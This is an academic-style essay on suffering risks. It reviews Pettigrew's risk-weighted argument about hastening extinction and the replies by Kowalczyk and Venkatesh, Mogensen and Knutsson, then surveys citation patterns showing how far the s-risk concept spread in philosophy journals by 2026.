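A calculation of the future's expected value counts a terrible future in proportion to its probability, so a very unlikely one may hardly matter. Two arguments support more caution without assuming that suffering matters more than happiness. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, argued in 2022 that risk-averse longtermists should want to hasten human extinction. Knutsson argued in 2025 that exposing others to a risk of extreme suffering requires special justification, especially when they have not consented and someone else would benefit.

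### Risk-weighted expected utility

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who must choose between two nature reserves. At the first she is certain to see 49 new species. At the second she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49. Yet it seems rational for her to choose the first.

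The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits this choice. In risk-weighted expected utility (REU), an outcome's weight depends on its probability and also on how it ranks among the possible outcomes:

REU = the sum, over all outcomes *x*, of [*r*(chance of *x* or better) − *r*(chance of better than *x*)] × *u*(*x*)

Here *u*(*x*) is the value of the outcome, and the risk function *r* turns each probability into a number between 0 and 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ, with *k* greater than 1, the formula shifts weight from better outcomes to worse ones. With *k* = 1.5, an even chance of 100 species gets a weight of 0.5¹·⁵, or about 0.35. The second reserve is then worth about 35 species to Sheila, and she should go to the first.

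### The calculation for a risk-averse longtermist

Pettigrew imagines a donor who accepts the total view, applied to human pleasure and pain. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. The donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that works to prevent human extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works to bring about a peaceful, painless end to humanity.

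Pettigrew considers four possible futures. In the best, ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years, which adds up to 10¹⁹ units. In the worst, the same number suffer for as long, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. In the other two, humanity either dies out within a century or has a future that is mediocre or fairly short. Pettigrew follows longtermists in assuming that the best future is much likelier than the worst, by a hundred to one. The table gives his values, his probabilities if the donor does nothing, and both sums with *k* = 1.5.

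| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected utility | Weight in REU | Contribution to REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Mediocre or fairly short | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | 9.9 × 10¹⁰ | 0.985 | 9.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 0.01 | 100 | 0.015 | 150 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | −10¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | −1.5 × 10¹² |
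| Total | | | 9.9 × 10¹³ | | −1.1 × 10¹² |

A donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. The other three probabilities shrink in proportion, each by about one part in 100,000. In risk-weighted terms, the smaller chance of misery adds about 15 million units, and the smaller chances of the happy and mediocre futures subtract about 5 million and 1.5 million, for a net gain of roughly 9 million. A donation to the Happy Future Fund has the opposite effects and loses about 9 million. A donor who maximized ordinary expected utility would instead choose the Happy Future Fund, because by that measure a donation to it gains about a billion units and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation loses as many.

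The ranking of the two charities reverses at a *k* of about 1.41, so a donor needs only moderate risk aversion to prefer the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew finds that this result holds under large changes to the probability of extinction and to the effect of the donation. He also argues that counting animals, digital minds or settlers in space would not help the longtermist, since the miserable future could grow along with the happy one. The result is less robust if art and science make the happy future better than its pleasures alone would. With *k* = 1.5, tripling the happy future's value is enough to reverse the ranking.

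The probability of the miserable future matters just as much, and nobody knows what it is. With *k* = 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation ranks higher only if that probability is above about one in 24 million. Pettigrew's figure of one in ten million is only about 2.4 times that threshold.

The result comes mainly from discounting the best future. The weight of the miserable future rises by only half, while the weight of the happy one falls to about a three-hundredth of its probability, because *p*¹·⁵ shrinks tiny probabilities drastically. A donor whose risk function is 0.41*p* + 0.59*p*² would also value an even chance of seeing 100 bird species as much as seeing 35 for certain, but would give the happy future a weight only about 2.4 times smaller than its probability. For this donor, the Happy Future Fund gains about 400 million units. Pettigrew's checks all use functions of the form *p*ᵏ. We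 can therefore infer little about whether risk aversion favors extinction from how people feel about even chances of seeing birds. We would need to know how they should treat chances of one in 100,000, and intuitions about those are much less reliable.

An earlier version of the paper, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), relied on somewhat different assumptions. In it, Pettigrew suggested that work for a happy future could make a miserable one more likely. For example, scientists who engineer dangerous viruses to prepare for them might give someone the means to hold whole societies to ransom. He also observed that if pain can be more intense than pleasure, even ordinary expected utility might favor the Quiet End Foundation.

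Pettigrew does not recommend donating to such a charity. He writes "I confess, I don't know" about what to conclude, and he hopes the paper will make people think harder about risk without changing where they give. Pettigrew (2024) remains agnostic in the article of the same title in *The Monist*. It seems to him that the conclusions must be wrong, but he cannot find the faulty step.

### Choosing for people with other attitudes to risk

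So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by adapting a principle from Buchak about choosing for others. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak argues that climate policy should put more weight on the worse possible consequences, partly because we don't know the risk attitudes of the future people it will affect. Her principle is to assume that a person has the most risk-averse attitude within reason unless we know otherwise. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, because it would forbid taking a risk for someone even if there were only a one in a million chance that they would object.

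On his version, if a choice could harm people, we should combine the attitudes to risk of everyone it affects and give extra weight to the more risk-averse. He asks us to imagine eight climbers roped together on a dangerous mountain. Five would want to go on to the summit and three would want to turn back, but the leader has to decide before she can ask them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. Studies suggest that most people are risk-averse, and he expects future people will be too. If that is right, even a donor who is indifferent to risk should give to the Quiet End Foundation. Buchak had drawn a very different conclusion from her own theory. Pettigrew reports that she argued in a 2019 lecture that we ought to spend money on averting extinction rather than on improving the health of people alive today.

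Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) replied to Pettigrew in the same issue of *The Monist*. They see little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk unless we are their elected representatives or legal proxies. They argue that the climbing case can be explained more simply, because the leader should not expose the others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. Consent also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk. Pettigrew could answer that agreeing to the operation is good evidence of that attitude. But the appeal to consent fits ordinary moral thinking better, and it doesn't require calculating a group's combined risk function.

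Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that Pettigrew's principle breaks down when our choices determine who will exist. Suppose you could have a child in your twenties who would be equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and who would grow up to be risk-averse. Or you could wait and have a different child, who would certainly have a fairly satisfying life but would grow up to love risk. Either choice would be wrong by the principle, because the first child's risk aversion implies that you should have waited, and the second child's love of risk implies that you should have taken the gamble.

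Pettigrew anticipated part of this problem. He proposes that we should avoid a gamble at least when every population that might exist would want us to. But two risk-averse populations can still disagree. In his own model, people with a *k* of 1.3 would favor the Happy Future Fund, while people with a *k* of 1.6 would favor the Quiet End Foundation.

### Mogensen on respect for people who may never exist

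Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, raises a related problem about what it means to respect people's attitudes to risk, since two approaches can give different answers. One is to evaluate each person's prospects using that person's own risk function, and then combine the results. The other, which Pettigrew uses, is to add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and apply a single risk function to the totals.

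Mogensen illustrates this with a lottery of 100 tickets. Under the first option, Afryea gets $1 million for certain and Beom-seok has a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Under the second, Afryea has an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing, while Beom-seok has an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Many people given such choices prefer the first option in each person's position, and Mogensen supposes that Afryea and Beom-seok do too. He assigns the tickets so that 89 of them give each person the same prize under both options, and with the other 11 the two people swap prizes. Whichever ticket is drawn, the pair receive the same two prizes under both options, so anyone who considers only total welfare must be indifferent between the options, although both people prefer the first.

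In *Utilitarianism and risk*, Pettigrew (2023) replies to a draft of Mogensen's paper. He argues that we have to justify our choice of risk function to the people affected, not the decision itself. In his example, two risk-averse people would each rather have 2 units for certain than an even chance of 5 or nothing. If exactly one of them is sure to win the 5, the gamble produces a total of 5 and the safe option a total of 4, so a utilitarian will choose the gamble against the wishes of both. Pettigrew accepts this because the utilitarian is pursuing the greatest total, while each person is thinking only of their own share.

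That defense works less well for Mogensen's lottery, where going against both people's wishes does not increase the total. Their risk attitudes make no difference to how a utilitarian ranks the two options, so it is hard to see how a utilitarian who picked the second would be respecting those attitudes. Mogensen claims that a principle whose whole appeal is respect for people's attitudes cannot permit overriding their unanimous preference in this case. He does not claim that overriding a unanimous preference is always wrong, which would beg the question against utilitarians.

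Evaluating each person's prospects separately is the obvious remedy, but it fails for the far future because someone who may never exist has no level of welfare in the outcomes where they don't exist, and so no overall prospect to evaluate. Counting only people who are certain to exist would leave out nearly everyone in the distant future. Some philosophers set the welfare of nonexistent people at zero, but Mogensen finds it incredible that someone who does not exist has a level of welfare.

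A third method rates each possible population by its members' prospects if that population exists, then applies a risk function to these ratings. Mogensen shows that this can lower an option's score merely because one more person might exist with a life worth living. In his example, the score falls from 6.67 to 4.56. Adding the person makes two possible outcomes contain the same people, so the method groups these outcomes and discounts for risk twice.

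Mogensen concludes that respect for other people's attitudes to risk gives consequentialists no reason to favor extinction. This is a strong reply to Pettigrew's argument about what everyone should do, but it does not affect a donor acting on their own risk aversion, because that donor needs no theory about how to combine other people's attitudes.

### Whether hastening extinction is the best way to avoid misery

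Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also reply that a donor who fears a long miserable future can try to prevent it directly, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. They argue that, for a given reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to make good or mediocre futures more likely than to make extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. With Pettigrew's numbers, the donation to the Quiet End Foundation cuts the chance of the miserable future by about one in a trillion, for a net gain of 9 million units. A charity that made the same cut by turning miserable futures into mediocre ones would gain the full 15 million, because it would not reduce the chance of a happy future.

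The comparison assumes that a donation can reduce the danger by the same amount either way. The direct approach might be harder, since threats such as tyranny can recur over a billion years, while extinction removes them for good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh respond that trying to hasten extinction would probably make misery more likely. Hardly anyone expects all of humanity to stop having children voluntarily, so the realistic methods would be ones like runaway climate change, weapons of mass destruction or reckless AI development, each of which could leave survivors in a worse world. In Pettigrew's model, the gain would disappear if these side effects restored about 60 percent of the danger that the donation had removed.

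This is the most damaging objection to Pettigrew's practical conclusion, but it concerns only how people should act. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh grant that they have not ruled out that an early extinction would be better than a late one. A risk-averse longtermist might therefore have no reason to regret a natural extinction, such as one caused by the asteroid in Crisp's example.

They also find that risk aversion weakens one of the usual reasons for survival, the hope that our descendants could prevent suffering elsewhere. Suppose there are two inhabited planets, ours and another, with a 30 percent chance that both become dystopias and a 70 percent chance that both become utopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. A sufficiently risk-averse person will want both planets empty. We can die out now, or wait to see whether it becomes possible to reach the other planet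 and stop civilization from arising there, which has an even chance of working. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting seems obviously better for someone who wants both planets empty. Waiting scores lower because it adds a middling outcome in which both planets are empty, and this takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this counts heavily against Buchak's theory. The example does show that avoiding risk and avoiding suffering are different aims, since a person concerned only with suffering would wait.

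Pettigrew's long miserable future would contain 10¹⁹ person-years, around two million times as many as humans have lived so far, assuming 50 years per person. If we count only human suffering, this future would easily be an s-risk, though including wild animals would make the comparison with Earth's past closer. The papers by Pettigrew, by Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, and by Mogensen all take up the idea of s-risks, but none of them uses the term or cites any work on the subject.

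They had some connections to the people who developed it. Pettigrew's paper first appeared as a Global Priorities Institute working paper. In it he thanks Adriano Mannino for long discussions. Mannino had written the 2015 policy paper on AI with Metzinger, Althaus and Gloor. Mogensen had already cited Althaus and Gloor's essay in his report on human survival.

### Knutsson on consent and pure benefits

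Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the climbing case with a duty not to impose serious risks of harm without consent, although they do not claim that there is such a duty. Knutsson thinks something close to it holds, and applies it to the whole future. His 2025 article cites the literature on s-risks throughout but cites none of the three papers on risk aversion.

Knutsson relies on a view about the ethics of risk instead of applying a general moral theory such as utilitarianism. The view, which he takes from the ethicist Christian Munthe, is that creating a risk always counts morally against an act, even if no harm results. Someone who stores explosives carelessly in an apartment building has acted badly even if the explosives never go off. To justify a risky act, we must therefore show that its benefits are greater than the expected harm and also be able to justify exposing the particular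 people who bear the risk.

A risk is harder to justify when the possible harm is extreme, when the person at risk hasn't consented, when someone else gets the benefit, or when the person who decides is the one who gains. Hardly anyone would object to an old hermit swimming alone, since he risks only his own life for his own enjoyment. Risking another person's life to make a fortune for oneself is far worse.

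The kind of benefit matters too. A pure benefit is one that does not reduce anything bad. Driving an injured person to the hospital slightly faster than is safe seems justified if treatment will save them from chronic pain, even though it slightly increases the risk to pedestrians, but it would not be justified merely to make someone's pleasure more intense. Many everyday pleasures are not pure benefits, because they also relieve boredom or frustration. A clearer candidate is coming into existence with a good life, since nobody would have been worse off without it.

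Knutsson finds all of these problems in plans to settle space and fill it with happy beings. The possible harm includes suffering more intense and more widespread than any so far. Future beings cannot consent, and the happy lives would be a pure benefit. They would also go to people other than the victims, because a good future and a terrible one would differ so much that different individuals would live in them. The victims of the terrible future would never have had a chance at the happy lives. Knutsson also rejects appeals to an impersonal good, such as the flourishing of civilization, and compares them to accepting the misery and death of innocent people for the sake of national glory.

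On Pettigrew's figures, survival brings an expected 10¹⁴ happy years and 10¹² miserable ones. His risk function gives the happy years much less weight. Knutsson instead uses his principles to question whether happiness for some people could justify imposing that misery on others. Knutsson's argument thus avoids having to weigh tiny probabilities, but it also gives no way to decide when a risk is small enough to accept.

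### Which measures against extinction remain

Knutsson separates the reasons for thinking extinction bad in order to decide what we may do to prevent it. One reason is that people would die. He calls these deaths personal disasters, meaning disasters that befall an individual, and thinks we should treat them like deaths in any other catastrophe. On his view, ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because there are more of them, not because a species ends.

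Another reason is that future happiness would never come about. Knutsson denies that this would be a disaster, just as nothing is wrong with a planet that has always been lifeless. A third is the loss of something valuable that already exists, such as a culture or the human species itself. He doubts that such things have value apart from individuals, and argues that even if they did, we would have to weigh that value against the risk of extreme suffering. He also thinks there is something selfish about a generation prolonging its own existence at the expense of those who come later.

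He concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally also reduce, or at least not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. Preventing wars between great powers, improving political institutions and some kinds of AI safety work would qualify. In an unfinished paper, Knutsson (2022) had defended the related position that people who think extinction less bad than continued existence may act on this view in moderate ways, for example when setting priorities.

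The 2025 article discusses two kinds of measures at more length. One is moral improvement, through education, social change or even biological enhancement. Most people would probably see more compassion, fairness and caution as improvements, whatever they think about s-risks. Knutsson also recommends contentment, including the attitude that there are already enough people and that an empty planet is fine as it is. This attitude would reduce the urge to fill the universe, but anyone who values creating happy lives would consider it a moral mistake.

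The other is to help the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defenses. This would relieve suffering now and might discourage future aggressors, and Knutsson considers conflict perhaps the most prominent risk factor for s-risks. He offers deterrence as a possibility and gives no evidence of how often such help prevents later wars. It might also prolong or widen some wars.

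Knutsson's rule is hard to defend when applied to measures that save people's lives. Deflecting an asteroid would prevent about eight billion deaths, so its benefit is not pure. It would also let humanity survive and possibly cause astronomical suffering later, so the rule, read literally, counts against it. But Knutsson's hospital example allows us to expose some people to a small risk to save others from serious harm, and he says that we should treat extinction by mass death like other mass deaths. We don't refuse to rescue people from an earthquake because their descendants might suffer or do harm. His principles therefore seem to permit more than his conclusion does, at least when the danger to people alive now is great and the risk of a terrible future is small.

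The argument is more convincing for projects that do little for anyone alive now, such as sending settlers to distant stars. The main benefit of such a project would be to create new happy lives, and delaying it would do no comparable harm to anyone.

### Does the argument prove too much about having children?

Parents also take a risk on someone else's behalf. Any child might develop an agonizing illness or suffer another personal disaster, and no child can consent to being born. A good life for the child would be a pure benefit in Knutsson's sense, and the parents, who make the decision, usually hope to gain too. If these features make it wrong to create a large future population, they also seem to make it wrong to have a child.

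One important difference is that the child who runs the risk is also the one who may enjoy the good life, whereas in Knutsson's account of the far future the victims and the beneficiaries are different people. But this doesn't fully separate the two cases. More than 100 million children are born every year, and it is practically certain that some of them will suffer terribly and will not benefit from the happy lives of the others. So although each child faces a gamble, humanity as a whole is following a policy under which some people suffer while others flourish.

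Knutsson accepts the implication, writing that not creating new beings is an exceptionally effective way to prevent personal disasters, both for those beings and for anyone they would have harmed. In response to the objection that falling birth rates could harm society, he suggests that choosing not to have a child may not count as imposing a risk on others, or may count for less. He does not rely on this suggestion, which would have the odd result that deflecting the asteroid might impose a risk while letting it hit would not.

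Readers who are sure that having children is usually permissible can use that belief against the argument. They can say that a lack of consent and a pure benefit call for a better justification, but that a good enough chance of a good life provides one. Knutsson's language allows for this, because he describes a hurdle that risky acts must clear, not an absolute ban. But if ordinary parents can clear it, perhaps people who work to prevent extinction can too, as long as the chance of a terrible life is low enough. To rule out their work while permitting parenthood, Knutsson would have to say how high the hurdle is and show that people born in the future will face more danger than a child born today.

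## How far the concept had spread by December 2026

By December 2026, authors in computing, futures studies, space policy and AI ethics had used the term "suffering risk" in journal articles, but those articles had few citations in the available counts. Philosophers had taken up the idea more often than the term. Knutsson's 2025 article on the ethics of risk is an exception, as it lists "s-risk" among its keywords.

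### Citation counts

In November 2025 PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy, listed 13 citations of Sotala and Gloor's article, then almost eight years old, and six of Saad and Bradley's paper on digital suffering, then about three years old. Saad and Bradley's paper, which does not rely on the term "s-risk", was gaining citations slightly faster, at about two a year against 1.6, though such small numbers prove little. Ćirković's reply to Torres had three PhilArchive citations, and Dung's article on AI suffering also had three while the archive still listed it as forthcoming.

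These counts are certainly too low. PhilArchive listed only 36 citations of Vincent Müller's 2020 entry on the ethics of AI and robotics in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a standard reference cited in many fields. A philosophy archive is even more likely to miss citations of Sotala and Gloor's article, which appeared in a computing journal.

A search found no separate citation count for Torres's 2018 article. Rankless' *Phil Torres*, a 2026 profile based on the open index OpenAlex, lists 172 citations for 14 indexed papers, and Rankless' *Kaj Sotala* lists 161 for nine. Neither total shows how many citations concern s-risks. Gloor is not among the ten co-authors on Sotala's profile, so OpenAlex may have missed the *Informatica* article or found few citations of it.

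Citation indexes don't capture all the attention these papers received. Readers have downloaded Sotala and Gloor's article from PhilArchive 723 times since January 2018, including 110 times in one recent six-month period. Danaher discussed Torres's argument on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions in the year it came out, which brought it to people who might not read *Futures*.

PhilArchive's list of works citing Sotala and Gloor includes Umbrello and Sorgner's paper on robots and *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, which Baum and colleagues published in *Foresight* in 2019. The *Foresight* paper's 14 authors included Sotala, Torres, Sandberg, and two of the guest editors who had selected Sotala and Gloor's article for *Informatica*. Its citation of the article shows that people who already knew the concept went on using it.

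### Fifteen journal articles

The table lists 15 of the main journal articles on s-risks or closely related questions. The last column shows whether each article uses the term or only discusses the idea.

| Year | Authors | Journal | Field | Author group | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sotala and Gloor | *Informatica* | Computing | Originating | Term |
| 2018 | Torres | *Futures* | Futures studies | Adjacent | Term |
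| 2018 | Handfield | *Journal of Moral Philosophy* | Moral philosophy | Outside | Idea |
| 2019 | Ćirković | *Futures* | Futures studies | Adjacent | Term |
| 2019 | Umbrello and Sorgner | *Philosophies* | AI ethics | Outside | Term |
| 2019 | Knutsson | *Inquiry* | Moral philosophy | Originating | Idea |
| 2021 | Kovic | *Futures* | Futures studies | Outside | Idea |
| 2021 | Metzinger | *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness* | Philosophy of mind | University, with ties | Idea |
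| 2022 | Gottlieb | *Space Policy* | Space policy | Outside | Term |
| 2022 | Saad and Bradley | *Inquiry* | AI ethics | Adjacent | Idea |
| 2023 | Dung | *Inquiry* | AI ethics | Outside | Idea |
| 2024 | Mogensen | *Journal of Philosophy* | Population ethics | Adjacent | Idea |
| 2024 | Pettigrew | *The Monist* | Decision theory | University, with ties | Idea |
| 2025 | Soryl and Sandberg | *Acta Astronautica* | Space science | Adjacent | Term |
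| 2025 | Knutsson | *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* | Ethics of risk | Originating | Term |

Metzinger and Pettigrew fit none of the three author groups. Both held ordinary university posts, but Metzinger had written a policy paper with Althaus and Gloor, and the Global Priorities Institute published Pettigrew's article as a working paper.

Seven of the 15 articles use the term. Two come from the originating community, three from adjacent authors and two from outside authors. One of the outside cases is less independent than it looks, because Rankless lists Umbrello among Torres's co-authors. Gottlieb is the clearest example of a scholar with no known ties who adopted the term.

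Both outside cases also changed the term's meaning. Umbrello and Sorgner set aside the question of scale, and Gottlieb narrowed the definition in the 2023 book chapter. A reader who met the term in either work would not learn the concept the Foundational Research Institute had in mind.

The term and the idea have also spread through different kinds of journals. Only one of the seven articles that use the term, Umbrello and Sorgner's, appeared in a general philosophy journal, while six of the eight that discuss only the idea appeared in philosophy journals. A different selection of articles would change the numbers, but probably not the pattern. Two obvious additions would be O'Brien's paper on seeding other planets and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's reply to Pettigrew, both philosophy papers that discuss the idea without using the term.

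A keyword search would give a misleading measure of the concept's spread. Sotala and Gloor used the keyword "suffering risk", Gottlieb used "suffering risks", and Knutsson used "s-risk" and "risk of astronomical future suffering". Ćirković named s-risks in the abstract of *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, but not in the keywords. Kovic took a "suffering-focused" view in an abstract that does not name s-risks. A Slovenian library record files Sotala and Gloor's article under computer science, so a search limited to ethics could miss the paper that started the journal literature.

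### Do these authors cite one another?

Knutsson's 2025 article cites 59 works, 21 of which have at least one author from the originating community. Only two of the 21 are journal articles. One is Sotala and Gloor's, and the other is by Knutsson and Munthe, on how to treat animals that may not be sentient. The rest are web essays, books, a talk and an unpublished manuscript.

Six of the 59 titles mention s-risks or astronomical suffering, and people from the originating community wrote all six. Knutsson cites two works by Torres on human extinction, but not Torres's 2018 article on suffering risks. He also cites nothing by Ćirković, Kovic, Gottlieb, Metzinger, or Umbrello and Sorgner. A reader relying on his references would not learn that anyone outside that community had used the term.

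In 2023 Gottlieb wrote that there had been an "influx" of arguments that space colonization poses a serious s-risk, and cited as examples Torres's and Kovic's articles, Deudney's book, and an essay by Tomasik. None of these four works is in Knutsson's list, and only Tomasik's essay is by someone closely involved in developing the concept.

Two philosophers wrote about s-risks two years apart and cited largely different sources, which suggests that the subject had not yet become a single field whose members felt obliged to answer one another. But two reference lists are a tiny sample, and each author chose works to suit an argument. Knutsson, for example, was writing about consent and had little reason to discuss interstellar war. A reference list also can't show what its author read but left out.

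*The importance of the distant future*, an article on objections to longtermism in a journal of the Complutense University of Madrid, cites Ćirković's reply to Torres. This shows that the dispute about settling space reached philosophers in Spain, but not that they took up s-risks, since Ćirković's paper is mainly a defense of settlement.

### Surveys and reference works

The *Foresight* paper by Baum and colleagues on the long-term future has no separate category for s-risks, even though Sotala and Torres helped write it. It sorts the possible paths of civilization into four types: staying roughly as it is, suffering a catastrophe, being transformed by technology, and expanding into space. These types describe what happens to a civilization without specifying how well its members live, so an s-risk could arise from either a technological transformation or expansion into space.

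The history of existential-risk research helps explain this. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide the field into three waves. Transhumanists, who hoped that technology would take people beyond their biological limits, started the field by studying the dangers of that technology. Effective altruists later gave it the longtermist aim of creating as much value as possible. The concept of s-risks came out of this later period. But researchers who mainly ask how humanity might lose a valuable future will tend to notice that loss before they notice the risk of suffering on a vast scale.

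General reference works contain little on suffering risks. Müller's encyclopedia entry has sections on topics such as privacy, bias, machine ethics and superintelligence, but none on the suffering of AI systems. The textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie includes s-risks in a note that students may skip. The most serious treatment is the entry on large-scale future suffering in the Global Priorities Institute's 2024 agenda, though the agenda is a guide for researchers choosing a topic.

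In a recent survey, Fernandez and colleagues warned that AI populations could reach "astronomical" scales, citing a 2021 paper by Shulman and Bostrom. Sotala and Gloor had also started from Bostrom's estimates of future populations. These estimates were by then widely known, so a writer could combine them with a concern about conscious AI and reach the same worry without having encountered the concept of an s-risk.

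### How selective were the journals?

The *Journal of Philosophy*, which published Mogensen's derivation of LTNU, is one of the most selective journals in the discipline. None of the articles that use the term appeared in a philosophy journal of similar standing. This doesn't show that such journals rejected them, since rejections rarely become public. Torres, Ćirković and Gottlieb had good reasons to choose journals about the future and space, whose readers would know the technical background.

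According to the dates printed on the articles, *Informatica* received Sotala and Gloor's manuscript on August 31, 2017, and published it that December. *Space Policy* received Gottlieb's in June 2021, got a revised version in November and accepted it in February 2022. Knutsson's 2025 article lists the same date for receipt and acceptance. A journal might print a single date for several reasons, such as recording only when the final version arrived, so the matching dates don't establish whether or how referees assessed the paper.

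The *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, where Knutsson's article appeared, belongs to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a small transhumanist think tank that Umbrello and Sorgner listed as an affiliation in 2019. Two of the seven articles that use the term are therefore connected to the same institute, and two others appeared in *Futures* as an argument and a reply. This means the seven articles reflect fewer than seven independent decisions to take up the subject.

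### Why the idea spread further than the term

Many philosophers may associate s-risks with negative utilitarianism, which few of them accept. Sotala and Gloor listed "suffering-focused ethics" as a keyword, although their argument did not depend on it. Philosophers who wanted to reach a broad audience might therefore avoid the term "s-risks".

The association with negative utilitarianism cannot have made the whole subject unacceptable, because a leading journal published Mogensen's article on LTNU, which is closer to the negative utilitarian's central claim than most writing on s-risks. People who reject negative utilitarianism have also used the term "s-risk", including Gottlieb, who denies that the Repugnant Conclusion is a good reason to give up the total view, and Ćirković, who is enthusiastic about settling the Galaxy. The association could explain some caution about the term, but there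 is little direct evidence that it did.

A simpler explanation is that philosophers already had the words they needed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Bibliography of Suffering-Focused Views* includes a 1995 paper by Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist on future generations and "interpersonal compensations", meaning benefits to some people that are supposed to make up for harm to others. The debate over LTNU is mainly about whether such compensation is always possible. The bibliography also includes David Benatar's 2006 book arguing that coming into existence is always a harm. Someone trained in this literature doesn't need a new term to ask whether a future with extreme suffering would be worse than extinction.

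Metzinger also used his own vocabulary, warning of an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a vast increase in unpleasant conscious experience. *The problem of artificial suffering* (Mlsbt, 2021) summarized Metzinger's paper for effective altruists, shortened the phrase to "ENP risk", and pointed out that the argument mattered for their thinking about s-risks. The connection was obvious to readers who knew both literatures, but Metzinger's argument did not depend on it.

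The history of "existential risk" counts somewhat against this explanation. Philosophers adopted the term after Bostrom introduced it in 2002, even though they could already talk about human extinction. The philosopher John Leslie had published a book on the subject, *The End of the World*, in 1996. One difference is that no ordinary phrase covers both extinction and the other outcomes that "existential risk" includes, while the Global Priorities Institute's phrase "large-scale future suffering" is close in meaning to "s-risk" and needs no explanation.

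S-risks are also hard to study. Nobody can observe a galactic civilization or test whether a future AI system will suffer, and no accepted theory of consciousness would settle whether it will. Sotala and Gloor gave no probabilities for their scenarios. Philosophers who wrote about related questions mostly chose ones they could answer without a forecast. Mogensen could derive LTNU from its premises whether or not anyone will ever live a tortured life, and Knutsson did not need to know how large a risk is to ask when imposing it is wrong.

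The difficulty of studying s-risks fits the kind of work philosophers have done, but it doesn't explain why s-risks have received less attention than other remote dangers. Difficulty might discourage scholars from entering the field, but the same is true of much existential-risk research. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI also depend on machines that did not exist when people began making those estimates, yet that subject attracted many more researchers. Torres and Ćirković argued in detail about interstellar wars, which are no easier to observe than suffering in software.

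The remaining explanation is that few people have had academic jobs in which they could work on s-risks. Sotala and Gloor gave a small institute as their only affiliation, and Kovic was an independent researcher. University lecturers need journal articles for promotion, while nonprofit employees can reach their intended readers immediately by publishing essays on their organization's website. That would explain why so few of the originating community's works in Knutsson's references are journal articles. People interested in the subject also move on to other work. Caleb Peppiatt, whose book against settling space came out in 2026, had recently been working full-time on the danger that AI could concentrate power.

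The availability of jobs cannot fully explain which academics use the term "suffering risks". The philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute had time, money and a mandate to study the long-term future, but they preferred other terms, while Gottlieb adopted it in an ordinary philosophy department. Posts may also be scarce partly because universities rarely create positions in a subject that few academics ask for.

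Existential risks and s-risks are both speculative subjects, and philosophers had language for both before the new terms arrived. But existential-risk research had centers at Oxford and Cambridge for years and did not begin with an unpopular moral theory. These differences are more likely than the shared features to explain why s-risks attracted fewer researchers. Existing vocabulary better explains why philosophers who did study vast future suffering seldom called it an s-risk. The evidence for why s-risks attracted fewer researchers is weaker, because the two fields differed in jobs, funding and moral outlook all at once.

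The closing of the two Oxford institutes in 2024 and 2025 may eventually provide a better test of whether research posts were the main constraint. If they were, authors working on adjacent topics should publish less on these questions in the following years. By December 2026 it was too early to tell, because philosophy journals are slow. Mogensen's article took about two years to go from working paper to print, so authors will have begun many of the articles published in 2026 and 2027 before the institutes closed.
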